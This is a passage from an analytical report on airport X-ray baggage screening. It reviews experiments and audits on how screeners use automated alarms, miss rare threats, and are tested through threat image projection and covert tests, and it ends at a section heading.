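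Screeners who saw the devices in bags may have become less willing to uphold alarms, less able to tell which ones were true, or both. The published percentages do not settle this, because two measures of the ability to tell true alarms from false ones disagree. The first, d', is about 1.3 in both groups when calculated from the shares of true and false alarms upheld, which suggests that only willingness changed. The second, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for unequal spread in the evidence for true and false alarms. It is 0.76 for these screeners and 0.97 for the other group, which suggests that they also judged alarms less well.

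The screeners' review of alarms achieved little more than raising the machine's alarm threshold would have. With devices in bags, their decisions on alarmed images would lower the hit rate from the machine's 75% to 34.5% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 0.7%. If the machine's scores for images with and without a device are normally distributed with equal variance, raising its threshold until the false-alarm rate was 0.7% would give a hit rate of 33%. With devices in trays, the screeners' decisions would give a hit rate of 43.5%, compared with 40% for a higher threshold with the same false-alarm rate. These figures exclude the screeners' decisions on images without an alarm.

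The group also measured the screeners' trust in the machine with a standard 12-item questionnaire. The answers did not correlate significantly with how often a screener followed the alarms. An airport that wants to know whether its screeners ignore true alarms therefore has to measure their decisions, because asking about trust is unlikely to reveal it.

Huegli and colleagues concluded that passengers could leave their devices in their bags if every alarm led to a second search. They based this on the machine's hit rate, because the experiment did not test automated decisions with any group. The inference is fairly safe for bombs that set off the alarm, because screeners could not clear those bags. Searching every bag that set off an alarm would also mean searching 9% of harmless bags, plus any others that screeners picked out.

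### When the screener is better than the machine

Screeners can also raise the hit rate above the machine's. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to professional screeners. The machine again had a hit rate of 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, but the screeners caught 90–93% of the bombs.

The group that caught 90% of the bombs must therefore have upheld at least 87% of the true alarms. If they had upheld fewer, they could not have reached 90% even by finding every bomb the machine missed.

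This experiment differed from the electronics experiment in using bombs of a kind that trained screeners recognise well, and in its PPV of 0.6 (48 of the machine's 80 alarms were true). Both differences should make people more willing to uphold true alarms, but the two experiments do not show how much each contributed. The researchers also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which somewhat inflates the average.

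The same study looked at alarms that marked the wrong part of an image containing a gun or a knife, and found that they could cause screeners to miss knives. For this reason, it still advised airports to send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search.

The experiments suggest that letting screeners overrule alarms does the most harm when the machine is better than they are at finding the target. They then have the least basis for judging an alarm, and they clear many correct ones. When the screener is the better detector, as with easier targets, screeners who can clear alarms lose few correct detections.

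### Graded alarms

If screeners ignore true alarms because they cannot tell them from false ones, one remedy is to show how confident the machine is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two formats in a simulated subway checkpoint. The ordinary format labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". The graded format added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the machine was less certain about.

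Eighteen graduate students searched images for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. They were split into three groups of six, whose machines were correct 70%, 80% and 90% of the time respectively, and Zhou told each group how reliable its machine was. Each student judged 100 images in each format and had nine seconds per image. Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images.

The graded labels did carry extra information. With the 70% machine, half of the ordinary "Danger" labels were correct. In the graded format, a forbidden item was present for 69% of "Danger" labels and 41% of "Warning" labels. If people respond to positive predictive value (PPV), they should follow a graded "Danger" more readily than an ordinary one and look harder at a "Warning".

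The results did not support this. With the 70% and 80% machines, d' did not differ significantly between the two formats. With the 90% machine, students did worse with graded labels (d' of 1.87) than with ordinary labels (about 2.8). The machine's own d' was 2.56.

The extra labels could not hurt an ideal user, who could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the added ambiguity caused stress and confusion. The result may also be largely due to chance, since each group had only six people. At 90% reliability, the machine gave an intermediate label to 16 images in 100. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the fall from 2.8 to 1.87 represents about ten extra errors per 100 images. To make that many extra errors, the students would have had to get most of those 16 images wrong, or do worse on images whose labels had not changed.

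The experiment is therefore weak evidence against graded alarms, and even weaker evidence against using them at airports, where screeners are trained and the targets include explosives. It does show that giving people more information does not automatically improve their decisions.

Zhou also tested a format that hid the images judged safe, so the students saw only the alarms. Zhou left this format out of the accuracy comparison but asked the students about trust. They were reluctant to rely on the 70% machine because it hid so many forbidden items from them. With the 90% machine, they rated the alarm-only format higher than either of the others, though only one of the five differences was statistically significant.

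### How close people come to the best use of an alarm

To judge how well people use a machine, one needs a standard for the best they could do. If a person and a machine have independent evidence and combine it perfectly, their joint sensitivity is

d'<sub>joint</sub> = √(d'<sub>person</sub>² + d'<sub>machine</sub>²)

This is an upper limit for ordinary alarms, because a yes-or-no answer passes on only part of the machine's evidence. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's baggage-screening study includes a much lower standard, a model in which people accept the aid's answer half the time.

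Zhou puts the students' own ability at a d' of about 2, although the experiment did not test them without the machine to confirm this. With that figure, both standards can be compared with the results for ordinary "Danger" and "Safe" labels.

| Machine's reliability | Machine alone | Accepting its answer half the time | Students with the machine | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
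| 80% | 1.68 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The students did better than the half-the-time rule at every level but stayed below the upper limit. With the 70% machine, they scored below their estimated unaided ability, so a poor machine may have made them worse. With the 90% machine, they added only about 11% to its sensitivity.

These results probably overstate how well people use such alarms. Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the machine, reasoning that the student must have misunderstood or disobeyed the instructions. But someone who followed the instructions and overruled a good machine too often would produce much the same data.

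The table does not show what threshold the students used for overruling an alarm. A screener can be good at telling true alarms from false ones and still clear too many true ones, because their threshold would be appropriate if a missed threat and a false alarm were equally bad. Training that improves recognition might not correct this.

### Clear instructions

When PPV is below 0.5, CASRA recommends that airports instruct screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search. It cites earlier research in which clear instructions helped prevent the cry-wolf effect, but the 2020 experiment did not include a group with such instructions.

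If screeners follow this instruction every time, the result is the same as an automated decision, but they can still break the instruction. In 2021, CASRA described the automated decision as usual for cabin explosives detection in most countries, while some countries still had screeners resolve alarms on screen.

Both remedies are limited by how many bags airports can search. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags, but reports simulations in which airports could search 5% without extra staff. The typical machine in the 2020 experiment had a 20% false-alarm rate, so the airports with the strongest reason to stop screeners from clearing alarms are also the least able to search the bags that screeners would have cleared.

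A less sensitive machine whose alarms no one can clear may find slightly more of the harder targets than a more sensitive machine whose alarms screeners can clear. The less sensitive machine, set to a higher threshold, had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an automated decision, it would catch at least 60% of the targets in the experiment, while the typical machine with on-screen alarm resolution caught at most about 57% of the harder ones.

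The margin is too small to prove that the first arrangement is better, because the share of alarms that screeners ignored is known only as "about half". But the 57% was calculated as if screeners found everything the machine missed, which is very unlikely. Screeners would still have to view every image, because they found most of the easier targets even when the machine raised no alarm.

Newer machines may produce few enough false alarms for airports to search every alarmed bag without missing as many explosives. By 2021, some multi-view machines with updated software had hit rates above 80% and false-alarm rates below 10%. Huegli and colleagues expect CT machines to reach hit rates of 80% or more with false-alarm rates of 5% or less.

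Screeners of checked baggage normally resolve alarms on screen, so a less drastic option is to give them a fixed procedure for doing so. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, conclude that such a procedure could further improve detection with 3D images. Screeners could still clear alarms, so the procedure's value depends on whether those who follow it uphold more of the true alarms.

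### Differences between the experiments and real checkpoints

In the airport experiments with published machine settings, between 26% and 60% of alarms were true, but at a checkpoint nearly all are false. CASRA puts the share of images with real or simulated explosives at only about 1–2%, even counting covert tests and TIP. If the typical machine from the 2020 experiment raised alarms on those images at its normal rate, between 4% and 8% of its alarms would be true. For a CT machine with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share would be 14–25%, which is still below the level at which screeners ignored half of the true alarms on harder targets.

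If 1.5% of images contain explosives, a machine with an 80% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be true.

If compliance keeps falling as PPV falls, screeners at work uphold an even smaller share of true alarms than screeners did in the experiments. The size of the difference is unknown because neither the 2020 experiment nor the electronics experiment tested a PPV below about 0.26. However, screeners at work could be more cautious about clearing alarms, because they have far more to lose from missing a real bomb than from a wrong answer in a simulation.

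The simulated machines also differ from real ones. In the electronics experiment and the 2025 experiment, specialists placed the red frames by hand to reach the chosen hit and false-alarm rates. They tried to place the frames realistically, but their choices determined how far the machine's errors overlapped with the screeners', and so how much combining the two could improve performance.

Finally, the participants knew that researchers were testing them. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) discusses this problem for an experiment on how long screeners can work without a break. Screeners in that experiment kept up a steady hit rate for an hour, whereas a study using TIP data from working checkpoints had found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. CASRA lists extra motivation under test, the quiet room and differences between the screeners as possible reasons. If motivation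 also makes screeners examine alarms more carefully, they will clear more true alarms at work than in an experiment. An automated decision would be unaffected, because it sends every alarmed bag to a search.

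## Experiments on threats that raise no alarm

When the machine raises no alarm on a bag containing a bomb, only a screener looking at the image can still stop the bag. The probability models used an assumed figure of one half for the share of these bombs that the reviewer finds. Experiments suggest that the real share depends heavily on how often people find anything when they search.

### Rare targets

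People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When Wolfe's group later repeated the experiment with X-ray images of bags, people missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 46% when one in 50 did.

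Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 officers who had just trained for US checkpoints. They also missed more targets when at most 5% of bags contained one than when half did. They detected more targets after a short run of images in which targets were common.

Much rarer targets are hard to study in a laboratory. If one image in 1,000 contains a target, a participant would have to judge 100,000 images to see 100 targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in X-ray images of bags. Thirty of the game's 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these items 73% of the time, compared with 8%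 for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

These frequencies are for particular items, so players overlooked rare items even though they often found others. Checkpoint screeners who find knives every week could overlook a bomb in the same way. But players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of the difference. Screeners, by contrast, study images of bombs in training, even though bombs are rare in passengers' bags.

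Mitroff and Biggs found that detection fell logarithmically with an item's frequency, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold drop. This pattern cannot continue down to one bomb in a billion bags, because the predicted detection rate would fall below zero long before that.

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect has two main explanations, and both may be true. People may adopt a stricter criterion, so that they need stronger evidence before they report a target, or they may stop searching too early and never look at the target. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes both changes as typical of searches for rare targets.

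A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, and experiments usually find that it does. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes the abstract of a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as expected if people had relaxed their criterion, but people did not give the usual answer, "target present", any faster. This counts against the idea that people miss rare targets simply because they rush their most frequent answer.

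Eye-tracking provides evidence that searchers stop early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that as targets become rarer, searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is no target.

The two causes of misses call for different help from a machine. An alarm that marks the suspect object makes the screener likely to look there, which prevents misses caused by ending the search too early. But a screener with a strict criterion for calling an object a threat can look at the marked object and still clear it. Without an alarm, the machine helps with neither problem.

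In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search for tools among photographs of other objects. Half could change their previous answer after the next image appeared.

| Prevalence | Targets missed without corrections | Targets missed with corrections |
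|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest targets before corrections and 10% after, so they noticed well over half of these mistakes themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct them. The evidence for this is thin, because each group had only ten people and each person saw about 20 targets at the lowest prevalence. Even after corrections, the second group missed more of the rarest targets than of the most common ones, of which they missed 4%.

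In the group that could not make corrections, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06% as targets became rarer. The group's hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, so the added misses could come entirely from a stricter criterion. But hasty "no" answers would also lower both rates, and the calculation depends on fewer than ten false alarms at each prevalence.

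Screeners work quickly enough to make hasty mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff cite average inspection times of 3–5 seconds per bag and recommend letting screeners go back to a bag, for instance by reversing the conveyor belt.

Other remedies have worked less well. Wolfe's group tried seven in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also increased false alarms. Threat image projection likewise gives screeners more targets and feedback (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

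### Bombs the machine missed

Trained screeners can find many of the bombs that a machine misses, at least when they see targets often. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the simulated machine raised no alarm on 16 of the 64 bombs. Screeners found 90–93% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60–72% of those 16, and more if they dismissed any true alarms.

These screeners had good reason to keep looking, because 24% of the images contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, and two in five alarms were wrong. Huegli and colleagues argue that a machine with so many false alarms cannot make screeners complacent. They also expect that screeners would detect fewer threats at a real checkpoint, where threats are much rarer. The 60–72% figure may also not apply to bombs that are harder to recognise.

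### Misplaced alarms

A threat can also go unmarked in a bag that does set off an alarm. For example, the machine may mark a harmless object but miss a knife elsewhere in the bag. Researchers call such an alarm a miscue.

Huegli and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the effect of miscues. Of the 112 professional screeners who took part, they analysed results from 99, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Each screener judged 534 images, including 32 with a gun and 32 with a knife. The machine raised 32 wrong alarms in every group. One group saw them all on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and the third saw half on each.

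Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when some of the alarms were misplaced. These screeners were no slower or faster than those who saw no misplaced alarms. The effect on guns was less clear, since only the group with both kinds of wrong alarm did significantly worse than the group without misplaced alarms.

The 8-point difference is an average over all knives. In the group whose wrong alarms were all misplaced, half of the knife images had a misplaced alarm. If those alarms caused the whole difference, they reduced detection by about 16 points on the images where they appeared. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had a misplaced alarm, yet knife detection was about equally poor. The reduction on those images would have to be around 32 points, unless screeners also became worse at finding knives in the other images.

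Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners who saw only misplaced alarms learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign that there was a threat elsewhere in the bag. Those in the mixed group could not learn this because half of their wrong alarms were on harmless bags. The groups may also have differed by chance, since each had only about 33 screeners.

Screeners most likely missed the knives because they stopped searching after they had dealt with the alarm. Huegli and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the areas that an aid had marked. They also cite an earlier experiment in which students missed most of the targets in images with misplaced alarms. Huegli and colleagues think the smaller effect in their own study may be due to colour, which makes banned items easier to see.

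The scoring may exaggerate the loss of security. Screeners had to click on the object they considered dangerous, and only a click on the real threat counted as a hit. If a screener upheld a misplaced alarm, this was scored as a miss, although in practice the bag would have gone to a second search, where an officer might have found the knife. This probably explains only part of the difference, because screeners recognised most of the misplaced alarms as wrong.

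If every alarm leads to a second search, an alarm on a harmless object can help officers find a knife elsewhere in the bag that the screener might have overlooked. The second search has to cover the whole bag, however, because an officer who checks only the marked object could also miss the knife.

### Reliance among screeners and students

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that measured reliance, the tendency to trust the machine when it raises no alarm. Thirty certified screeners and 30 students searched grey X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of each group had an automated aid.

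Participants with the aid could choose a red frame around the suspect object, a warning that did not show where the object was, or no help at all. A warning without a location might reduce the risk that people search only the marked area. Because participants chose the format themselves, the experiment does not show which format works best. In earlier research by the same group, automated detection helped untrained people find guns and knives.

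The hit and false-alarm rates below come from the group averages for d' and the criterion, assuming normal distributions with equal variance.

| Group | d' | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 84% | 9% |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 67% | 15% |

The aid made students better at distinguishing bags with a target from harmless ones. The screeners did not improve significantly at this, but mostly became more willing to report a target, which raised both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate.

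The aid was right 75% of the time when it indicated a target and 100% of the time when it did not. Screeners reported a target on 76% of the images with an alarm and cleared 96% of those without one, compared with 58% and 88% for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues infer that screeners were better than students at judging the aid's reliability.

Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the reliance measure mostly reflects how well people judge harmless bags. The aid never missed a target, so every image without an alarm was harmless, and a skilled person could clear it while ignoring the aid. Working alone, screeners cleared about 94% of harmless images and students about 89%, close to the reliance figures of 96% and 88%.

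The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would catch a threat that the machine missed. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing this. Trust ratings did not predict reliance in either group, though students who trusted the aid more reported targets more often when it raised an alarm. These correlations come from only 12 screeners and 15 students, so they are weak evidence either way.

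### Aids that miss threats and aids that raise false alarms

False alarms and misses might affect people differently. False alarms reduce compliance through the cry-wolf effect, while misses reduce reliance by giving people a reason to check for themselves when there is no alarm. Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006, when participants flew a simulated drone while an automated aid monitored the system for failures. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer responses to the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks, probably because people spent more time checking the system themselves.

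The separation between compliance and reliance is not complete. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, an aid that often missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance, but one that often raised false alarms reduced both. Earlier studies had found that people often perform worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with an equally accurate aid prone to misses. In 2011, Rice and McCarley found the same difference in simulated baggage screening, even when both kinds of error were equally noticeable. But the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment did better with the aid that gave more false alarms, so neither kind of error is worse in every task.

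At a real checkpoint, screeners learn far more about the machine's false alarms than about its misses. If a machine has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a screener who views 1,000 bags a day sees about 50 false alarms. If one bag in a billion contains a bomb, the machine misses one bomb in every five billion bags, so the screener would encounter a miss about once in five million working days. Experience on the job can therefore teach screeners to distrust alarms, but it cannot teach them how often the machine misses a bomb.

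This matters if an airport raises the threshold to make alarms more credible. Replacing the typical machine in the 2020 experiment with the higher-threshold one would increase the number of bombs that raise no alarm from 14 to 40 in every 100, and screeners would not learn from everyday experience to search those bags more carefully.

### Viewing only the bags with alarms

When screeners view only the images that raise an alarm, a machine with a hit rate of 80% lets through 20 bombs in every 100 without human review. Viewing every image would stop 12 of those 20 if screeners could find 60% of them, the lower end of the range from the 2025 experiment. It would stop six if low prevalence cut that share to 30%.

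In return, alarm-only viewing gives staff much more time for each alarm. Viewing 1,000 bags at 4 seconds an image takes about 67 minutes. If only 50 of them raise an alarm, the same staff could spend 80 seconds on each of those images in the same total time.

To make up for the 12 lost bombs, screeners would have to use this time to raise the share of true alarms they uphold by 15 percentage points, or by 7.5 points to make up for six. Either gain may be possible where screeners would otherwise clear about half of the true alarms, as they did for harder targets in the 2020 experiment. Screeners who already uphold 90% of true alarms cannot gain 15 points.

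Giving screeners more time may not help much. Making people answer more slowly did not improve detection in Wolfe's experiments, although those people had to find the target themselves. An alarm shows the screener where to look, so the screener can use the extra time to decide what the object is. Extra time may be most useful with three-dimensional images, which take longer to examine.

If every alarm leads to a search, nobody needs extra time to judge alarms from the image. Viewing only the bags that raise an alarm then has no advantage in detection over viewing every bag, and the only reason to skip the other bags is the cost of viewing them.

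As assumed earlier, a miss costs $3 billion, a false alarm $5 and an hour of staff time $20. Four seconds of viewing then costs about 2 cents. If the screener also stops 3% of harmless bags, the extra searches add 15 cents per bag viewed, for a total of 17 cents. At one bomb in a billion bags, viewing a bag that raised no alarm prevents an expected loss of 38 cents if screeners find 60% of the bombs the machine missed, and 19 cents if they find 30%. Viewing is worthwhile in both cases, though only barely in the second. At one bomb in 10 billion bags, the benefit is less than 4 cents in both cases.

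Screeners already have to check images of cabin bags for guns and knives, so also looking for bombs takes much less extra work. Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners keep looking for bombs even if every explosives alarm leads to a second search, because machines still miss some bombs that screeners can recognise.

### Prevalence among bags with alarms

Alarm-only viewing also raises the prevalence of threats among the images that screeners see, which should reduce the prevalence effect. The increase is easy to calculate:

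prevalence among viewed images = prevalence among all bags × machine hit rate / share of bags with an alarm

The hit rate cannot exceed 1, so if the machine raises an alarm on 5% of bags, the prevalence among viewed images is at most 20 times (1/0.05) the prevalence among all bags. With a hit rate of 80%, it is 16 times as high. The table shows the upper limit.

| Prevalence among all bags | Highest possible prevalence among viewed images |
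|---|---:|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 500 million |

A twentyfold increase in prevalence would matter a great deal if threats were already fairly common. For example, it would raise a prevalence of 0.1% to 2%, and the experiments found large differences between those levels. But the increase would bring prevalence to 1% only if one bag in 2,000 contained a threat, and Wolfe and colleagues found that people still missed 30% of targets at 1%. If one bag in a billion contained a bomb, a machine could bring the prevalence among viewed images up to 1% only if it flagged at most one bag in 10 million.

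Suppose that a screener views 150,000 images a year for 40 years and that one bag in a billion contains a bomb. If the screener views every bag, the chance of ever seeing a real bomb is about one in 170. If the screener views only bags that trigger an alarm, and the machine never misses a bomb, the chance is about one in nine, so most such screeners would see only false alarms and test images in their careers.

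## Records and covert tests from working checkpoints

Checkpoints produce plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about misses. Officers who search a bag after an alarm and find nothing know at once that the alarm was probably false. But if a screener passes a bag containing a threat, nobody learns of the mistake unless it goes off or someone happens to find it later.

An airport can therefore estimate its false-alarm rate from its own logs, but not its hit rate, because it does not know how many threats got through. A checkpoint that found 50 knives last year may have found nearly all the knives passengers carried, or one in ten. To estimate misses, airports add known threats to the stream, as images or physical test items. They can also ask an expert to re-examine stored images of bags that passed.

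### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) measures how often screeners recognise threats during ordinary work. The software adds a stored image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener should respond as if the threat were real. The software then records the response and gives feedback. Because the threat was never in the scanner, TIP tests the screener's performance, not the machine's ability to detect explosives.

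Screeners can be taken off screening for a poor TIP score. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return. In the United States, each airport's security director reviews the scores monthly and sends officers who fall below a secret target for more training. But one month's score is a rough guide to a screener's true hit rate. If a screener catches 88 of 100 TIP images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%.

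A change in the average score over several years is also hard to interpret because the test images change. According to the GAO's 2016 report on screener testing, TSA staff may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one. They may also re-examine an image that screeners often miss, in case it is unrealistically hard. The average can therefore fall even if no screener gets worse.

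TIP also depends on the images looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues took 600 TIP images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport and had 51 of its screeners rate them. By the screeners' ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. In typical flaws, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. An unlikely situation might be a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. When the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had one of these problems, compared with 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

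Such images could inflate the score, because a screener may notice the flaw instead of the threat. The airport's average TIP hit rate was 88%. If screeners had caught all of the unrealistic images, they would have caught 82% of the others, so the inflation is at most about six percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, because screeners rated only 14% of the images as artificial when the researchers asked for a general impression, before asking about particular flaws.

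A larger uncertainty is whether the stored threats resemble those attackers would bring. TIP makes threats more common in the stream of images, which would also help screeners find a real bomb in that stream. But the game data on rare items suggest that people can overlook an unfamiliar object even when they often find others. A hit rate of 88% on library images may not apply to a device unlike anything in the library.

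TIP results also let researchers study fatigue in real work, as in the field study that found a decline after ten minutes of heavy workload. At four seconds an image, with TIP on 2% of images, a screener sees only about three test images in ten minutes, so researchers must pool results from many sessions to detect such a decline. The pooled results may also reflect other differences between busy and quiet periods, such as the bags passengers bring, which an experiment can hold constant.

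### Missing data from US airports

TSA policy required every airport to send its TIP results to a national database each month. The GAO found that nearly 14% of airports sent none in the 2013 fiscal year. Others may have sent only part of their results, and the TSA had no routine way of checking.

The agency gave several reasons. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the TIP software, so airports switched TIP off on them for long periods between 2009 and 2012. Older machines could not upload results automatically, and some airports did not send them by hand. A few airports had only seasonal flights or had lost all their flights. The TSA had planned to add automatic uploading but paused the work after hackers breached another federal agency, the Office of Personnel Management.

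By 2014 all airports in the two highest risk categories were reporting, but the share of airports not reporting had generally grown in the two lowest. Readers could therefore have learned little about small airports from a national average. The GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends and published no scores.

Airports that had switched TIP off lacked TIP records, and their screeners no longer saw the artificial targets that are supposed to counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Nobody could measure whether the screeners were missing more threats as a result.

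The TSA had not analysed the national results for trends either, because it regarded TIP mainly as a tool for local managers. Managers at all ten airports the auditors contacted used the scores to decide who needed training. This helps individual screeners, but it cannot reveal kinds of threat that screeners miss across the country. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the GAO's recommendations to collect complete results and analyse them nationally.

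### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to take a prohibited item through a working checkpoint without the officers knowing it is a test. Covert tests cover parts of the system that TIP leaves out, including the scanner and the physical search.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who audits the department independently of the TSA, ran tests that became public in 2015 and 2017. Officials described the results in general terms and kept the details classified. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* called the 2015 failure rates for body scanners "extremely high". John Roth, then the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the results surprised neither his office nor the TSA. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results.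 In June 2015 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered the TSA to revise its screening procedures and retrain every officer and supervisor.

*OIG-17-112 Report* (Damm, 2023), a Freedom of Information Act request for the 2017 report, gives the report's date as 27 September. The report found weaknesses in the equipment and in how officers did their jobs. International Airport Review quoted a member of Congress who called the classified briefing "disturbing" and mentioned eight recommendations, which the TSA accepted. Without failure rates for the two years, outsiders cannot tell whether the retraining helped.

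The TSA also ran about 6,500 tests a year itself, and the results were too favourable. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. The TSA suspected that officers had often realised they were being tested. Managers at seven of the ten airports the GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the officers would not recognise. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones later narrowed, which TSA officials attributed to closer communication with local managers.

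As in the experiments, people who know they are being tested probably try harder, so the measured hit rate is likely higher than the everyday one.

The inspector general's most recent tests led to a dispute over who could read the findings. On 26 August 2025 Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Secretary Kristi Noem an urgent letter about one of them, according to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Cuffari's office issued its final report on 1 November 2025. Noem told lawmakers that her department had already carried out every recommendation, but Cuffari wrote on 4 March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. In April, WTOP News (2026) reported that the TSA had still not sent the formal response due within 90 days.

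Hiding the details of a weakness from possible attackers makes sense. But the TSA trains the officers and buys the scanners, and it cannot use a finding to correct either if its leaders are not allowed to read it.

### Why a failed test may not identify the cause

A failed covert test shows that an item got through. The scanner may have raised no alarm, or an officer may have dismissed a correct alarm or searched and found nothing. Sometimes the procedure itself is at fault, even though everyone followed it.

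Suppose a scanner detects 50% of test items, officers find 90% of the items it flags, and nobody finds the items it misses. The checkpoint then stops 45% of the items. If the scanner instead detects 90% and officers find only half of the items it flags, the checkpoint also stops 45%. The overall score doesn't show that the first checkpoint needs better equipment while the second needs better searches.

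Testers can separate these causes only if they know what the scanner did in each test, and even then there may be few tests. If 10 of 20 tests fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Dividing those ten failures among several causes leaves very little evidence about any of them.

The programmes also measure different things. The TSA's large programme mainly assessed whether officers followed procedures. The inspector general's 2015 tests and those run by the TSA's inspection office also covered the technology and the procedures themselves. The inspection office varies its tests between airports, which makes the results hard to compare, according to the GAO. It also designs them around current intelligence to expose weaknesses, so their failure rate is not an estimate of the share of ordinary threats that get through.

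Covert tests measure misses but not false alarms. An airport could pass nearly every test by thoroughly searching every passenger and bag. If pass rates rise after retraining, officers may have become better at recognising threats, or they may have lowered their threshold for a search. Only a record of searches over the same period could distinguish between these explanations.

### Inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 images

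Stored images let researchers count missed threats and false alarms on real luggage. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, used 33,819 baggage images from checkpoints at a hub airport. Inspectors, more than 100 in all, had already decided whether to reject each bag. The researchers, who included staff of a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, ran the same images through a detection model they had developed. An expert then judged which decisions were correct.

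The expert judged that the inspectors should have rejected 8,627 of the images and cleared 25,192. The targets were contraband in general, not explosives. Power banks made up 82% of the inspectors' rejections, and most of the rest were cosmetics, liquids and lighters.

The counts in the table come from Huang and colleagues or are sums of their counts. The percentages are calculated from those counts, with misses as a share of the 8,627 contraband images and false alarms as a share of the 25,192 harmless ones.

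| Who must reject the bag | Contraband missed | Miss rate | Harmless images rejected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspector alone | 840 | 9.7% | 1,224 | 4.9% |
| Model alone | 339 | 3.9% | 4,952 | 19.7% |
| Both inspector and model | 1,179 | 13.7% | 479 | 1.9% |
| Either inspector or model | 0 recorded | 0% | 5,697 | 22.6% |

The model missed less contraband than the inspectors but rejected four times as many harmless images. Huang and colleagues conclude from the lower miss rate that the model offers a larger safety margin, though the difference may come from its lower threshold. If both distributions are normal with equal variance, d' is about 2.95 for the inspectors and about 2.6 for the model. At the model's false-alarm rate, the inspectors would then have missed only about 2% of the contraband. With the unequal variances that Sterchi and colleagues recommend for human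 screeners, the inspectors would have missed about 4.5%, slightly more than the model, so the comparison does not settle which was the better detector.

### Requiring both to reject

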